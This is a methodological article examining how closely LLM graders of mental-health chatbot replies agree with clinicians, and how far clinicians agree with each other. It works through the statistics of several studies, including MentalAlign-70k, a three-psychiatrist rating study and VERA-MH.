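| Grader | Correlation with experts | Items scored above the experts | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.93 | 40 of 48 (83%) | +0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 39 of 48 (81%) | +0.61 |
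| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.81 | 36 of 48 (75%) | +0.73 |

The models mostly ranked the replies in the same order as the experts but gave them higher scores. ChatGPT-4o's scores were high enough, on average, that a reply the experts rated slightly inappropriate (−0.5) would be rated slightly appropriate.

SIRI-2's own score adds up the distances from the experts' ratings, so it does penalize leniency, and a lower score is better. Claude scored 36.7, ChatGPT 45.7 and Gemini 54.5. In earlier studies, master's-level counselors averaged 54.7 before suicide-intervention training and 41.0 after it. So although the models were lenient, Claude and ChatGPT were clearly closer to the experts than the counselors were before training, and Gemini was about as close as those counselors.

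The inventory includes both good and bad replies by design, and the experts' scores had an SD of 2.22 points. High correlations are easier to reach on such a mix than on chatbot replies that are nearly all acceptable. The published means and SDs imply that even absolute agreement would be high, with an ICC of about 0.87 for ChatGPT-4o despite its leniency. These models are now more than two years old, so the study is mainly useful as an example of how a model can correlate highly with experts and still score more leniently than they do.

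### MentalAlign-70k

The largest study to use ICCs on mental-health replies is *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, which appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and at a conference in March 2026. Its dataset, MentalAlign-70k, has 1,000 messages in which people describe their problems, taken from three collections of counseling exchanges. Each message has ten replies, nine from language models and one from the original data. Human therapists wrote the original replies, though AI had reworded some of them.

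Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes: guidance, informativeness, relevance, safety, empathy, helpfulness and understanding. They did not know where each reply came from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini scored the same replies with the same rubric. This produced 70,000 ratings from each model and 70,000 from the experts.

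The table gives results for three of the attributes. Leniency is the grader's average score minus the experts'. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures rather than reported there, as explained below.

| Attribute and grader | Consistency ICC (95% interval) | Absolute-agreement ICC | Leniency | Consistency ICC, single replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Guidance** | | | | |
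| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 (0.76–0.98) | 0.84 | +0.25 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 (0.65–0.98) | 0.48 | +0.77 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 (0.56–0.96) | 0.68 | +0.49 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.95 (0.74–0.98) | 0.79 | +0.44 | 0.61 |
| **Empathy** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 (0.43–0.96) | 0.47 | +0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 (0.33–0.89) | 0.29 | +0.82 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 (0.40–0.92) | 0.38 | +0.70 | 0.44 |
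| o4-mini | 0.88 (0.48–0.95) | 0.50 | +0.58 | 0.48 |
| **Safety** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.69 (0.33–0.96) | 0.60 | +0.12 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 (0.12–0.86) | 0.28 | +0.22 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 (0.08–0.87) | 0.22 | +0.21 | 0.35 |
| o4-mini | 0.26 (0.08–0.70) | 0.12 | +0.25 | 0.26 |

The graders gave higher scores than the experts in 26 of the 28 combinations of grader and attribute, all except Claude and o4-mini on informativeness. This leniency was largest for empathy, which is why the two ICCs are so far apart there. GPT-4o's leniency on empathy was close to ChatGPT-4o's on SIRI-2 (0.82 and 0.86 points), but its absolute-agreement ICC was 0.29, compared with roughly 0.87 for ChatGPT-4o. The scales differ, but the main reason is that the scores in MentalAlign-70k were much less spread out.

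The paper treats steady leniency as correctable because a developer can subtract it. Subtraction works for averages but less well for single replies near the top of the scale. GPT-4o's average empathy score was 4.78, so it must have given 5 to most replies. Subtracting 0.82 turns all those 5s into 4.18 and can't recover the distinctions the experts made among those replies.

### Nine averages instead of 9,000 replies

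Before calculating the ICCs, the researchers averaged each rater's scores for each source of replies over all 1,000 conversations, to remove variation caused by differences between conversations. They also dropped the chatbot most closely related to each grader, so each published ICC compares nine pairs of averages. It measures whether a grader and the experts agree on which sources write better replies overall, not whether they agree about any particular reply.

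A grader could reach an ICC of 1 on the chatbots' average scores by recognizing each chatbot's style and always giving that chatbot's usual score, without ever distinguishing a good reply from a bad one by the same chatbot.

The paper also reports, for about 8,930 single replies per grader, the SDs of both sets of scores, the leniency and the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the grader's score and the experts'. Those figures are enough to calculate the consistency ICC on single replies:

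(variance of experts' scores + variance of grader's scores + leniency² − mean squared error) ÷ (variance of experts' scores + variance of grader's scores)

For GPT-4o on empathy, this is (0.95 + 0.36 + 0.67 − 1.39) ÷ (0.95 + 0.36) = 0.45, compared with 0.84 on the averages. For guidance, the four graders' values drop from 0.85–0.95 on the averages to 0.53–0.61. On a typical single reply, their guidance score differed from the experts' by about a point.

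Differences between sources raise even the single-reply figures somewhat. Among replies from the same source, the correlation for guidance is only about 0.4. The high ICCs are therefore some evidence for using the grader to rank chatbots, but poor evidence for using it to flag individual replies or to reward them in training.

The ranking evidence is also weaker than 70,000 ratings would suggest. The paper describes the nine sources as models, but its averages are consistent only with eight chatbots plus the therapists. The therapists' replies scored far below the rest, at about 2.1 for guidance, while the nine chatbots ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. The therapists account for roughly 60% of the variation in the experts' average scores for guidance and two thirds for empathy. Much of a grader's high ICC therefore comes from scoring the therapists low, and the ICC for chatbots alone would probably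 be lower.

This may also explain why the intervals for empathy are so wide. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing nine sources at random, with repeats allowed, and about a third of these draws leave out the therapists.

Averaging over 1,000 conversations removes nearly all random disagreement, so what remains is mostly consistent differences in how the experts and the graders rate particular sources. The clearest case is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the experts ranked seventh of the nine chatbots overall, with an average of 4.18. The three graders not made by Anthropic all ranked it fourth, a difference that more conversations wouldn't resolve.

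### Why the safety ICCs are low

The consistency ICCs for safety range from 0.26 to 0.69, and the paper concludes that graders can't yet rate safety reliably. But the experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots ran only from 4.46 to 4.96, so restriction of range may well have lowered the ICCs.

GPT-4o was closer to the experts on safety than on guidance, but its ICC was lower for safety (0.48 compared with 0.85) because the sources differed less in safety. After setting aside leniency, its averages typically differed from the experts' by about 0.18 points on safety and 0.33 on guidance. In the paper's figures for GPT-4o, the variance between sources was 0.015 for safety and 0.31 for guidance, while the noise variance was 0.016 for safety and 0.056 for guidance. If the sources had differed as much in safety as in guidance, with the same noise, its safety ICC would have been 0.31 ÷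 (0.31 + 0.016) = 0.95. The same calculation gives between 0.95 and 0.97 for the other three graders.

The narrow range is therefore enough to explain the low figures arithmetically, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Raters have little room to disagree when scores are close to the maximum, so the noise would presumably grow if the sources differed more. And o4-mini and Claude rated nearly the same replies but reached 0.26 and 0.69. The experts' narrow range can't account for that gap by itself, although the intervals are wide enough that chance could have contributed.

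The scores for single replies show a weakness in o4-mini's grading of safety. It gave almost every reply a 5, including many that the experts marked down. Its scores averaged 4.97, with an SD of 0.32. The experts' scores averaged 4.72, with an SD of 0.73, which is only possible if they gave some replies 3 or less.

In a smaller study by the same team, *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 4,500 replies from the same nine chatbots. Qwen 2.5 scored 3 or less for safety on 10% of its replies and Qwen 3 on 8.2%, while no other chatbot exceeded 1%. Some of the low scores may reflect broken output rather than dangerous advice, since in the paper's worked example Qwen 2.5 did not produce a coherent reply.

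Averages are a poor way to find rare failures. If a chatbot earns a 5 for safety on 99% of its replies and a 1 on the rest, its average is 4.96. The dangerous 1% lowers the average by 0.04 points, far less than the typical gap between the graders' averages and the experts'. The ICC on such averages therefore would not show whether a grader catches those replies.

The reliability labels in the paper don't help much here. The paper sorts the 28 results into "good", "moderate" and "poor" by the width of the interval, with cut-offs that divide the observed widths into rough thirds. About a third of the results would therefore be labelled "good" even if every interval were wide. GPT-4o's guidance scores are labelled "good" with an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.48.

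### A trained grader and the missing expert baseline

*Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (Rahman, Badawi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, shows how far averaged and single-reply results can differ. The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reproduce the human ratings and called the resulting grader TheraJudge. It reached consistency ICCs between 0.88 and 0.99, again calculated from nine averages. Its mean ICC over the seven attributes was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the four earlier graders.

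The improvement on individual scores looks more modest. TheraJudge's typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.82 points, compared with 0.96 for Claude in the earlier study, which used different test replies. An error of 0.82 points on a five-point scale is hard to reconcile with an ICC of 0.95 unless the error refers to single replies and the ICC to averages. The ICC for safety was again the least certain, at 0.88 with an interval from 0.56 to 0.96.

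We can't tell whether a single-reply ICC of around 0.5 is bad without knowing how well the experts agree with each other, and *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* doesn't report that. Its three experts may not have rated the same replies. The paper puts the work at 5 to 10 minutes per conversation and 80 to 170 hours in total, which is about what 1,000 conversations would take if only one expert read each. In the smaller study, both experts rated every reply, but Badawi and colleagues report the experts' pooled scores rather than their agreement.

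Rahman and colleagues report that three clinicians who rated 267 replies all agreed 96% of the time, averaged over seven attributes. This figure counts the clinicians as agreeing if their scores were all 1–2 or all 3–5, and it is not corrected for chance. The replies had already gone through a process meant to improve them, and their average scores ran from 4.17 for guidance to 4.98 for safety. With so few inadequate replies, clinicians could agree this often even if they couldn't agree on which replies were inadequate.

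The three psychiatrists' ratings in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* suggest that the experts' own consistency can't be taken for granted. A grader with an ICC of 0.50 is a poor substitute for an expert if two experts would reach 0.90 on single replies, but if they would reach only 0.50, the grader agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does.

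## How far clinicians agree with each other

Clinicians' consistency with each other limits how well any grader can agree with them. Suppose each clinician's score combines the reply's real quality with random error, and two clinicians' scores correlate at 0.40. A grader that measured real quality perfectly would correlate at only 0.63 (the square root of 0.40) with either clinician, so a correlation of 0.60 would be close to the best possible result. If the two clinicians correlated at 0.90, the limit would be 0.95, and 0.60 would be poor.

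A fair assessment of a grader's agreement with clinicians requires knowing how far clinicians agree with each other on the same responses, measured with the same statistic. A clinician baseline from a different sample of responses is only a rough guide.

The calculation also assumes that clinicians' disagreements are random errors around a right answer. Researchers dispute whether that is true of mental-health replies.

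### Agreement on psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatrists have studied their own agreement for decades, mostly on diagnosis. Before the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual (DSM-5) was published in 2013, clinicians at 11 academic centers in the United States and Canada tested its definitions on patients. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports kappas for 23 diagnoses. The highest was 0.78, for major neurocognitive disorder (the manual's term for dementia). Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder. Three newly proposed diagnoses had kappas close to zero: mixed anxiety-depressive disorder in adults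 (−0.004) and in children (0.05), and nonsuicidal self-injury (−0.03).

The low figure for depression is surprising because the condition is common and its definition had not changed since the previous edition. Regier and colleagues attribute it partly to patients having several disorders at once. If one clinician diagnoses PTSD, depression, anxiety and an alcohol problem, and another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. Agreement also varied between clinics. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at one clinic and 0.27 at another.

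These kappas can't be used directly as a baseline for ratings of chatbot replies. A patient may tell two interviewers different things, whereas raters of a chatbot's reply all read the same text. Reliability scores tend to be higher when raters review the same material, as Psychiatric News explained.

A newer study comes closer to the task of rating a fixed text. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, had 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnose written cases. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. Agreement differed little with training, with an alpha of 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among residents. It varied much more from case to case. For one case, 94% of the doctors chose bipolar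 disorder. For another, which the researchers had written as a case of schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia.

Agreement of 55% is better than it sounds, because with so many diagnoses to choose from, two doctors would agree by chance only 13% of the time. Alpha is (0.55 − 0.13) ÷ (1 − 0.13) = 0.48. With only two categories, chance agreement is much higher, so the same alpha would require a much higher percentage of agreement.

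### OpenAI's 71–77%

In an October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. OpenAI called this "fair" reliability. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, of which 677 concerned psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; 630 concerned suicide and self-harm; and 507 concerned emotional reliance on the chatbot.

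Kappa can't be calculated from these percentages, because chance agreement depends on what share of responses the experts called undesirable. The table shows what kappa would be if two experts called the same share of responses undesirable.

| Share called undesirable | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
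| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 74.5% | −0.14 | 0.10 |

Kappa for a pair of experts can't exceed about 0.47 at 71% agreement or 0.56 at 77%, even if the two use the categories at different rates. So agreement beyond chance may have been lower among OpenAI's experts than among the doctors who matched on only 55% of diagnoses.

OpenAI doesn't report what share of the responses were undesirable, how many experts rated each one, or which statistic "fair" describes. If the word comes from the Landis and Koch scale, kappa was between 0.20 and 0.40, which would fit a sample with about a quarter of the responses undesirable, but that is a guess. Undesirable responses were presumably not rare, because the conversations were deliberately hard.

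OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores from its LLM graders, including a rise from 0.27 to 0.93 on a new mental-health test after a model update. It gives no agreement statistic for clinicians, so readers can't tell how the graders compare with them.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed and most pessimistic study of disagreement among clinicians on chatbot replies. It examined whether psychiatrists agree well enough for their ratings to serve as a standard, and did not test an LLM grader.

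The team wrote 90 user messages covering ten kinds of risk, from suicidal thoughts to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in severity and directness. For example, one user with a drinking problem mentions only that an after-work routine has become more elaborate, while another says they are drinking more and have terrible hangovers. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, for a total of 360 replies.

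Three psychiatrists, with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience, first calibrated for 90 minutes by reviewing the scales, discussing what each level meant, rating practice examples and talking through their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them. They scored eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and every level had a written description.

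The table gives the single-rater ICC, Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average score. The ICC measures absolute agreement (ICC(2,1) in the paper), so it is lower when some psychiatrists score more strictly than others.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) (95% interval) | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 (0.051–0.123) | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
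| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 (0.087–0.247) | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 (0.102–0.272) | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 (0.124–0.289) | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 (0.158–0.252) | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 (0.177–0.333) | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 (0.205–0.345) | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
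| Active listening | 0.295 (0.218–0.369) | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all eight factors fall below it. Pooling all the ratings gives an ICC of 0.269, and averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises that to 0.525. The pooled ICC of 0.269 is higher than the eight factors' average of 0.21, probably because pooling counts differences between factors as real variation. This raises the ICC when raters all score harm higher than boundaries, even if they disagree about which replies have good boundaries.

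How much the psychiatrists disagreed also depended on which chatbot wrote the reply. On boundaries, for instance, they disagreed more about GPT-5's replies than about any other model's. A baseline for clinician agreement measured on one chatbot's replies may therefore not hold for another's.

### The negative alpha for boundaries

Jafari and colleagues emphasize most the result for boundaries, the factor that covers how clearly a chatbot states its limits and when it recommends professional help. Alpha was −0.203, with an interval entirely below zero. They interpret this to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low.

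A constant gap in strictness can also make alpha negative, even when two clinicians rank the replies identically. Suppose one psychiatrist scores four replies 3, 3, 4 and 4, and another scores them 1, 1, 2 and 2. Alpha, calculated from squared differences, is −0.40, because two scores for the same reply are further apart on average than two scores drawn at random from all eight. The absolute-agreement ICC is positive, at 0.14.

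The real data look like a noisier version of this example. The ICC for boundaries is small but positive, and its interval excludes zero. An ICC of this kind is positive only if the raters' scores tend, on average, to rise and fall together, so the rankings were weakly aligned rather than reversed.

Most of the gap comes from Rater C, who gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%) and so barely ranked them. Jafari and colleagues point out that Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where Rater A gave a 4, but this adds little because it is close to Rater C's overall rate of 92%.

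The gap in strictness is still a real disagreement. If a developer required at least a 3 for boundaries, nearly every reply would fail under Rater C's scores, but all would pass under Rater A's, which ranged from 3 to 5. The paper doesn't report the consistency ICC, so it's unclear how well the psychiatrists would agree if their scores were adjusted for strictness.

### The harm ratings

For the two harm factors, restriction of range is a more likely problem. The three psychiatrists' ratings averaged about 4.3 for severity and 4.4 for likelihood, the highest of any factor. A 4 for severity means minor omissions that are very unlikely to hurt anyone, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. The psychiatrists must have considered most of the replies fairly safe, so the low ICCs are weak evidence about whether psychiatrists can agree that a reply is dangerous. To test that, researchers would need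 a sample with a larger number of dangerous replies.

A narrow range of scores can't fully explain the differences in ICC. Empathy and active listening have similar averages (3.6 and 3.7), but empathy has the lower ICC, probably because Raters A and C were 1.24 points apart on it.

The paper also misinterprets Rater C's harm scores. By its own rubric, 5 is the safest score on both harm scales, so Rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78, the highest of any rater, were the most lenient. The paper instead takes them to mean that Rater C saw the replies as more harmful than the others did. Rater C was also the strictest on empathy and boundaries, and apparently thought the replies were unlikely to hurt anyone but lacked warmth and candor about being an AI, which could be a coherent view.

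### Disagreement by type of risk

Jafari and colleagues conclude that clinicians disagreed most on the most safety-critical replies, and more on suicide and self-harm than on any other category. Each category has 36 replies. They measure disagreement with the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a reply's three scores from their mean. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have a deviation of 0.67.

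| What the reply might do | Mean absolute deviation |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforce hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Support suicidal ideation | 0.598 |
| Support non-suicidal self-harm | 0.566 |
| Collude with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforce hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encourage avoidance | 0.492 |
| Support continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforce obsessive behaviors | 0.475 |
| Reinforce distorted body image | 0.469 |
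| Punish ADHD behaviors | 0.461 |

Psychiatrists seem to have disagreed more about psychosis, suicide and self-harm than about the other problems. Hallucinations are at the top of the table, but the difference of 0.004 between them and suicidal ideation is too small to matter.

The differences are also small. Suicidal ideation and ADHD are 0.137 points apart on a five-point scale, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.256. Changing three in five sets of scores from 4, 4 and 5 to 3, 4 and 5 would produce roughly the same difference. The paper gives a p-value of 0.022 for this pair, but ten categories make 45 possible pairs, and these two come from opposite ends of the ranking. If the researchers chose the pair after seeing the results, the p-value overstates the evidence.

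The individual replies support the paper's claim better than the averages do. The psychiatrists disagreed only slightly more about a typical reply on suicide than about one on ADHD. But suicide and self-harm, the subject of a fifth of all replies, accounted for seven of the ten they disagreed about most. Six of those seven were written to users with severe symptoms.

### Different philosophies or a loose rubric

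After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three clinical outlooks. Rater A put safety first, checking whether each reply could hurt someone, and generally passed harmless replies even if they had limited therapeutic use. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and never try again. Rater C stressed cultural context, and said a reply could suit one community and be completely wrong for another.

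Rater C gave high scores for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists' disagreement is principled and that averaging erases it. On the boundaries rubric, for example, a 4 means that the chatbot clearly states its role and recommends professional care when warranted, and a 2 means that it gives no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. If Rater A gives a reply 4 and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3, which means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still mildly over-directive. A grader that matched the average perfectly would therefore reproduce a judgment that neither psychiatrist made.

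Jafari and colleagues also doubt that more discussion would help. The psychiatrists had already gone through calibration, and longer sessions might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. Discussion can settle only questions that have a right answer, and Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." They therefore recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before they rate, keeping ratings from different outlooks separate, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review.

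The same rubric supports a less philosophical explanation. Its levels for boundaries each combine several criteria, and a reply can meet some of them but not others. For example, no level describes a reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't diagnose or prescribe, and recommends a therapist. A rater who focuses on the missing disclaimer will choose 2, and one who focuses on the recommendation will choose 4. This is very close to how Raters C and A explained their scores.

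The researchers could have split the factor into three yes/no criteria: "says that it is an AI or not a clinician", "gives a diagnosis or treatment plan" and "recommends professional care when warranted". Raters A and C would then probably have agreed on most replies, at least on the first criterion. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but that disagreement would be about how to weight the first criterion, and the ratings would record what each reply contained.

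Two correlations also point to broad factors. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between them. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, which suggests that an overall impression drove both.

Jafari and colleagues stress that the disagreement was systematic. Systematic disagreement can reflect different principles, but it can also come from error, since two raters who misread a level in different ways may disagree in the same direction every time. Boberg and colleagues also found systematic patterns among their doctors, some of which arose because doctors didn't apply a rule. The diagnostic manual they used ranks schizophrenia above obsessive-compulsive disorder when a patient meets the criteria for both, yet many doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. The researchers had not told them to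 work through the criteria.

The interviews can't establish that the psychiatrists disagreed because of their different outlooks either. The researchers held them after the ratings and used them to explain the statistical patterns, so the psychiatrists may have been justifying their scores in hindsight. The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't show whether another culturally oriented psychiatrist would rate as Rater C did. Each psychiatrist also rated every reply only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, since the same psychiatrist might score the same replies differently a month later.

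Studies with more specific rubrics generally report better agreement. Bentley and colleagues found an alpha of 0.77 among clinicians using their 30-item form, and agreement rose further after VERA-MH later switched to narrow questions. Standardized diagnostic interviews are loosely comparable. They reached a pooled kappa of 0.69 in a meta-analysis of 46 studies, reported in HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026), though results varied greatly between studies. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rubric, because the raters, their training and the material also differ.

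*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both readings. Two clinically trained raters from a university counseling program coded 60 replies from GPT-5.6 to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They marked whether each of nine behaviors was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The researchers combined these ratings into three scores and calculated quadratically weighted kappas.

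| Score | What it covers | Weighted kappa (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soothe | Comforting the user and validating feelings | 0.80 (0.58–0.90) |
| Reframe | Offering another way to see the situation | 0.69 (0.39–0.85) |
| Endorse | Agreeing with the user's account of causes and blame | 0.40 (0.04–0.64) |

The first two figures are far above anything in Jafari and colleagues' table, so clinically trained people can agree well on some qualities of a supportive reply. The raters still disagreed about endorsement, although the rubric defined it and the researchers had deliberately picked replies with both low and high endorsement, which should make a high kappa easier to reach. Even with a definition, raters have to judge whether a reply accepts the user's version of events or only the feelings about it. However, the interval is very wide, and two raters can't show how well clinicians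 in general would agree.

Raters need more than the rubric to agree closely. When 94 members of the public used a simplified version, the ICC for a single rater was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsement, which is in the same range as the psychiatrists' ICCs in Jafari and colleagues' study. Training in how to apply a rubric probably matters as much as its wording.

A direct test would have the same clinicians rate the same replies twice, once on broad factors and once on specific criteria, and repeat some of the ratings weeks later. If agreement rose sharply with the specific criteria, the rubric was the main problem. If clinicians were consistent with themselves but still disagreed with each other, differences in clinical philosophy would be a much stronger explanation.

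On boundaries, the rubric probably made the psychiatrists' disagreement look larger and vaguer than it was, but they did differ on whether a chatbot must remind people in distress that it is an AI. VERA-MH's rubric settles that question by classing a missing reminder as suboptimal but with low potential for harm. Clinicians who follow that rule can agree with each other whether or not they believe it, so part of their agreement reflects the rubric writers' decision.

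## Comparing a grader with the clinician baseline

Once researchers have measured how much clinicians agree with each other, they can compare a grader with that baseline in three ways. They can score the grader against one clinician at a time, score it against a consensus label, or add it to the panel as one more rater and see whether the panel's agreement falls. The three methods give the same grader different numbers, so a comparison is fair only if they measured the clinicians' agreement the same way.

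### One grader, several scores

Suppose each clinician correctly judges 80% of safe replies and 80% of unsafe replies, and clinicians make errors independently. Two clinicians then give the same verdict on 68% of replies, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. An LLM grader with the same accuracy and independent errors also agrees with any one clinician on 68% of replies.

A majority vote of three clinicians is right on 90% of replies, because the vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. The same grader agrees with this vote on 74% of replies. A paper that reported 74% for the grader and 68% for the clinicians would seem to show that the grader was better than a clinician, although this example assumes they are equally accurate. The grader's figure is higher because the consensus label is less noisy than one clinician's label.

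The opposite mistake is to score each clinician against a consensus that includes their own vote. A clinician then disagrees with the consensus only when both colleagues vote the other way, so the clinicians reach 84% agreement and the grader looks ten points worse than them. A fair comparison takes the reference labels from the same number of clinicians in both cases and always excludes the rater being tested.

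Adding the grader to the panel avoids this problem but makes a poor grader hard to notice. Three clinicians and a grader form six pairs, only three of which include the grader. If the clinicians' alpha is 0.77 and the grader's agreement with each of them is only 0.57, the panel's alpha falls to about 0.67. With seven clinicians, it falls only to about 0.72. Replacing a clinician with the grader is a stricter test, since in a panel of three, two of the three pairs then include the grader. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* cites a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues that tried both methods on ratings of clinical summaries and found no significant change in reliability.

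### The √r limit

The square-root limit on a grader's correlation with one clinician, which was 0.63 when two clinicians correlated at 0.40, also explains how a grader can agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other. It comes from splitting each clinician's score into a shared part, which reflects what all the clinicians respond to in a reply, and an individual part, which is unrelated to anyone else's. The correlation between two clinicians is then

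r = V(shared) ÷ (V(shared) + V(individual))

where V is variance, as before. If a grader's scores matched the shared part exactly, their covariance with any clinician's scores would be V(shared). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

V(shared) ÷ √(V(shared) × (V(shared) + V(individual))) = √r

If the clinicians' ratings correlate with each other at r = 0.27, the grader's correlation with each clinician can reach 0.52, almost twice as high. It can exceed that only if the grader also reproduces the part of a clinician's ratings that the other clinicians don't share.

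The limit is higher when the reference is an average of several clinicians. The table compares a perfect grader with a fourth clinician who is no better than the other three.

| Two clinicians (r) | Perfect grader and one clinician (√r) | Fourth clinician and average of three | Perfect grader and average of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
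| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

In the first row, a grader that correlated at 0.38 with the average of three clinicians would do only as well as a fourth clinician, even though 0.38 is higher than the baseline of 0.27.

Graders can beat the clinician baseline most easily on tasks where clinicians agree least. If a grader's correlation with the shared part of the clinicians' ratings is g, its correlation with one clinician is g × √r, which is higher than r whenever g is higher than √r. When r is 0.27, the pooled ICC for Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists, a g of 0.53 is enough, so the grader can miss nearly three quarters of the variation in what the clinicians share. When r is 0.80, g has to be at least 0.90.

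A grader can beat the clinician baseline without being more accurate than the clinicians, because what their ratings have in common includes shared mistakes and any errors in the rubric. If all the clinicians overrate long replies, a grader that also overrates them will agree with the clinicians better than one that doesn't.

A grader can also agree with clinicians more often than they agree with each other if its judgments fall between theirs. Suppose a strict clinician passes 60 of 100 replies, and a lenient one passes the same 60 and 20 more. The clinicians agree on 80 replies. A grader that passes the first 60 and ten of the other 20 agrees with each clinician on 90. If the strict clinician is right, the grader has still passed ten bad replies.

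In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist, a resident and an LLM grader rated 640 answers to eye patients' questions. The comparison with the clinician baseline is fair because every kappa is between two individual raters. For accuracy, kappa was 0.79 between the grader and the ophthalmologist, 0.75 between the grader and the resident, and 0.66 between the two doctors. This may be because the ophthalmologist scored more strictly than the resident and the grader fell somewhere between them. On completeness, the doctors agreed more with each other (0.57) than with the grader (0.44 and 0.47). A single overall comparison would have hidden this difference between accuracy and completeness.

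### VERA-MH's 0.81 and 0.77

In June 2026, Bentley and colleagues published the most detailed comparison for suicide-related conversations. The three clinicians who rated each simulated conversation had an alpha of 0.77 (95% interval 0.71–0.82), above the 0.70 minimum the study had set for reliable agreement. The table gives each grader's alpha with the consensus label, with the psychologist on each panel, and across five of its own runs.

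| Grader | Consensus label (95% interval) | Psychologist | Five repeat runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 (0.75–0.87) | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 (0.75–0.87) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 (0.70–0.84) | 0.76 | 0.92 |

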